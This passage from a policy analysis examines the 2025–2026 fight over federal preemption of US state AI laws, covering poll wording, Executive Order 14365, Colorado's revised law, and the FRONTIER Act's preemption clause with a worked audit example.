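| Tech Oversight Project | Trump has signed an order restricting state AI laws | 57% | 24% | 18% |
| AI Policy Institute | None given | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Demand Progress | A federal minimum, or a single standard | 53% | 34% | 13% |
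| Demand Progress | Congress has passed a federal standard | 56% | 31% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute | The federal government may also regulate AI | 49% | 37% | 14% |

The December poll is the best comparison with TechNet's because the same pollster ran both, only about three weeks apart. In December, only 24% chose the answer that states should be prohibited from passing AI laws, even though it included TechNet's main argument, "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations". In TechNet's earlier poll, 75% wanted a single national policy. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks. The more likely explanation is that TechNet's question offered voters a national policy, while the December question offered a prohibition.

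The opening questions in these polls also steered voters. Demand Progress began by asking whether people trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence over AI policy. The Tech Oversight Project first asked what voters thought of Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and asked about a White House dinner both men attended.

The last three rows of the table are closest to the choice between a federal floor, which states could exceed, and a ceiling, which they could not. Demand Progress asked people to choose between a minimum federal standard and a single one under which "states should not be able to pass additional regulations beyond that". Respondents preferred the floor by 53% to 34%, but only 1,529 of the original 2,257 people answered this question, and it came after several others that presented preemption as a Republican project. Republicans, however, preferred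 the ceiling by 46% to 38%. In the AI Policy Institute's January poll, they also leaned towards letting federal law override state laws, by 45% to 42%. The agreement between parties in TechNet's polls therefore weakens when people are told that states would lose their power to go further.

### National standards and state laws together

TechNet's claim that voters want Washington to lead has better support. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults which level of government should lead on regulating AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. The center used a probability-based panel, which generally represents the public better than a panel of volunteers. A third of respondents were unsure, which again suggests that TechNet's forced choice may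 have hidden a lot of uncertainty.

Voters can want the federal government to lead on AI regulation and still want states to have a role. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters. In that poll, 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 39% said the same of state governments; voters could choose this answer for both.

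*Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, and the polling firm GBAO. In that survey, 76% agreed that the country needs national standards to protect against harm while keeping its lead in AI, the same percentage as in TechNet's June poll. But only 37% supported eliminating state laws that slow AI down. At least 39% of the sample (76% minus 37%) therefore wanted national standards but did not support eliminating those state laws.

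In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters when states should be able to regulate AI. Half said states should be allowed to do so "until Congress passes federal legislation", 20% said states should be able to set their own rules with no such limit, and 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI at all, according to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). So 70% of respondents, and 67% of Republicans, would have let states regulate for the time being. This result counts against a moratorium but is more favorable to TechNet's original request. If "until" means that state regulation ends when Congress acts, 66% (the 50% plus the 16%) would accept a national law that replaced the states' laws.

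That is hard to reconcile with the Demand Progress poll, in which 56% wanted states to keep the power to add rules after Congress had set a standard. The answer choices probably explain much of the difference. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll could choose a compromise on timing, but not a federal minimum that states could exceed. Neither question described the state protections that voters might lose.

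In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project asked a more specific question in the districts of two House members behind a federal preemption bill. In Jay Obernolte's California district, 56% of 866 likely voters opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. In Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district, 63% of 637 opposed weakening existing laws on the subject, according to the group's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). But few people will say they want a safety law weakened, and voters might well have answered differently if asked about replacing those laws with a national one.

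## The executive order and the federal bills of 2026

After the Senate's 99–1 vote, supporters of preemption looked for other ways to achieve it. In September 2025 Ted Cruz published a framework for AI legislation that included federal standards to head off burdensome state laws. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules but not from state rules. In TechNet's statement, Moore thanked Cruz for the framework but did not mention preemption. Congress passed no legislation based on the framework.

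In October, TechNet (2025) made a more specific request in a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked for a moratorium on state legislation about "the development of frontier AI models" until federal standards existed, much as it had in March. States would keep some power to regulate high-risk consumer uses that no existing law covered. But TechNet also wanted to override any state rule that reduced access to publicly available data, which could include privacy laws unrelated to frontier models.

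### The defense bill

In November, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and few members like to vote against. TechNet published a second fact sheet, in which Moore asked for "carefully crafted preemption provisions", a softer phrase than the "full federal preemption" of 2024.

In the fact sheet, TechNet promised that well-structured preemption would not stop states from enforcing or enacting laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. One of its two cited sources was the text of the June 2025 budget bill, which exempted only generally applicable laws. Keeping TechNet's promise would require a broader exemption, and the fact sheet included no wording for one.

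The leaders dropped the idea on 2 December 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

### How the order works

A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and agency action. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would lose their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its broadband network. Trump attached this condition without a vote in Congress, which Cruz had needed for a similar one in June 2025.

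Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

The administration makes two main legal arguments. The first is that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that the Constitution forbids them, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Supreme Court made that harder to argue in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The second is that some state laws conflict with existing federal law, which is difficult to show because Congress has passed no general AI statute.

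In TechNet's statement, Moore called the order "an important step" but said the administration's efforts had to be "complemented by congressional action". She also described the year's 1,000 state bills as "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements", though most never became law.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler is right, but the order can still have an effect. The Justice Department can ask a judge to strike down a state law, and the state may give way before the judge rules. Butler's objection is stronger against the agencies, which can preempt state law only if Congress has given them that power.

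### Colorado, the FTC and the other states

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted, but the lawsuits may not be the only reason. Polis had backed the federal moratorium a year earlier, so he was not a strong defender of the original Act.

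On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. In it, the FTC argued that federal law implicitly overrides a statute such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Under the executive order's reasoning, a developer forced to alter accurate outputs would be deceiving its customers, which federal law prohibits. But Colorado had already replaced its Act by July. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement also doesn't bind judges, and the argument would not apply to most state AI laws. A duty to report accidents, for example, doesn't make a developer deceive anyone.

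No court appears to have tested either theory. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

The order also did not stop states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI. In May, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The White House had more success in Utah, where Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports after the White House called it unfixable. He plans to bring it back next session.

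### What TechNet wanted from Congress

In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the 2025 compromise, published a draft bill to write Trump's order into law. She now wanted "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This was partly consistent with her position in 2025, when she had objected to overriding the states before federal protections existed, because her draft included protections for children and creators.

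The White House published its own legislative framework on 20 March, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". TechNet welcomed the framework. In TechNet's statement, Moore asked for a federal law with a risk-based approach focused on high-risk uses and national security. She also called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop "science-based standards", and for a national policy that would avoid a patchwork of state laws while protecting consumers and workers.

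TechNet's October letter gives a better idea of what the NIST standards would do. TechNet wanted regulators to presume that companies following NIST's existing voluntary framework for managing AI risks had met key legal obligations. It wanted new AI-specific rules only where existing law left a gap. TechNet's national standard would therefore consist largely of voluntary guidance and laws that already apply to everyone. This plan is clearer than the one in its 2024 letter, but it would not create a federal equivalent of state requirements that developers report safety incidents.

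### The June draft

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft bill with much heavier federal duties for AI developers. The 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers of frontier models would have faced federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

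Accounts of the draft differed on whether existing state laws would survive it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that state laws such as Illinois's would survive. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

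TechNet responded politely to the draft but didn't commit to supporting it. Moore said in TechNet's statement that the draft should "help advance the long-overdue conversation in Congress". The draft contained two things TechNet had asked for, preemption aimed at development and the text of the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill TechNet has endorsed repeatedly. It also included new duties for TechNet's largest members, which may explain TechNet's caution, though Moore didn't give a reason.

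### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three tiers of requirements. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

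Under the preemption clause in Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state or locality may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas.

"Adopt or enforce" is stricter than the House moratorium of 2025, which let states pass AI laws but not enforce them.

"New" is the most troublesome word, because the bill doesn't define it. If it means "later than this Act", California could keep enforcing SB 53 and would lose only the power to add to it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors evidently intend a broader reading. But a judge would start with the text, and California would have a respectable argument for the narrower one.

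"Artificial intelligence developers" covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys one. The federal duties apply to far fewer companies. A developer whose largest model took 10^25 operations to train would have no duties under the Act, yet no state could newly require it to disclose how it manages catastrophic risks. This gap could widen because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If dangerous models come to need less computing power to train, only Congress could bring them under the Act.

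The three subject areas are transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bill confines transparency and auditing to catastrophic risk, but it defines incident reporting more loosely, to include "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If a state required chatbot developers to report cases in which an adult harmed himself after a conversation, a developer could argue that section 9(b) forbids the requirement. The state could answer that the heading of that paragraph refers only to "frontier AI".

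Section 9(c) then lists what states keep:

- generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers
- rules for those who deploy or use AI, provided they put no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, test or release models
- laws protecting minors from harms caused by AI
- rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI

The third exception would protect Minnesota's proposed ban on companion chatbots for minors, without the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that had worried child-safety groups in 2025. Laws on deepfakes or hiring discrimination would mostly fall outside the three areas anyway. The Act would therefore leave most of the differing state laws in place and displace the ones that are already most alike.

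ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would probably survive, though, because section 9 doesn't list employee protection among its subjects. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports Fiefia's complaint about a three-year ban in the "Frontier AI Act" ("Three years is a lifetime in AI"), but that limit was in the June draft. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

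The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have adopted the industry's vocabulary. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, promised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

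### From ceiling to floor

On 19 November Trahan proposed turning section 9(b) into floor preemption, which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the Act. She has published a summary but not the full text.

Displacing Illinois's law would change which frontier developers must be audited. The Illinois audit requirement depends only on a developer's revenue, which must exceed $500 million a year, while the federal requirement also depends on how much the developer spends on AI. Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, and section 9(b) displaces existing laws, as the sponsors intend.

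| | Annual revenue | AI spending over three years | Audit required, bill as introduced | Audit required, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $600 million | $900 million | None | Illinois |
| Company B | $100 million | $2 billion | Federal | Federal |
| Company C | $10 billion | $30 billion | Federal | Federal, possibly also Illinois |

As introduced, the bill would free Company A from the Illinois audit without requiring a federal one. A federal floor would preserve the Illinois audit for Company A only if the Illinois law counted as "more protective" than the bill. That is uncertain because the Illinois law is stricter for Company A but weaker for Company B. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might find the Illinois audit preempted, but a judge who compared them company by company would keep it for Company A. Company C might face both audits, though one firm could probably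 do both because the federal and Illinois tests of an auditor's independence would be nearly the same.

No public TechNet position on the FRONTIER Act or on a federal floor could readily be found, nor could any TechNet statement on preemption since August 2026. This is weak evidence that TechNet has no position, because trade associations often make their case to committee staff in private. Its past requests suggest that it would prefer the July version, which replaces state laws on frontier models with national standards. A floor would fall short of the "single federal standard" TechNet asked for in 2024.

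### Before the new Congress

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wanted a harmonized national approach. He gave a good example of conflicting laws. Some states require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information websites would need to do so. But the FRONTIER Act expressly leaves age verification for minors to the states, so neither version of the bill would resolve that conflict.

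Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary preemption rules. If Congress did that, a floor and a ceiling would differ only if a state later wanted to go further.

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also let the government block unsafe models and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still divided over who should run the safety tests.

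H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. If that House passes a federal floor, which states can exceed, and the Senate passes a ceiling, which they can't, the two chambers will have to agree on which one becomes law. Trump, who asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, would then have to sign it.
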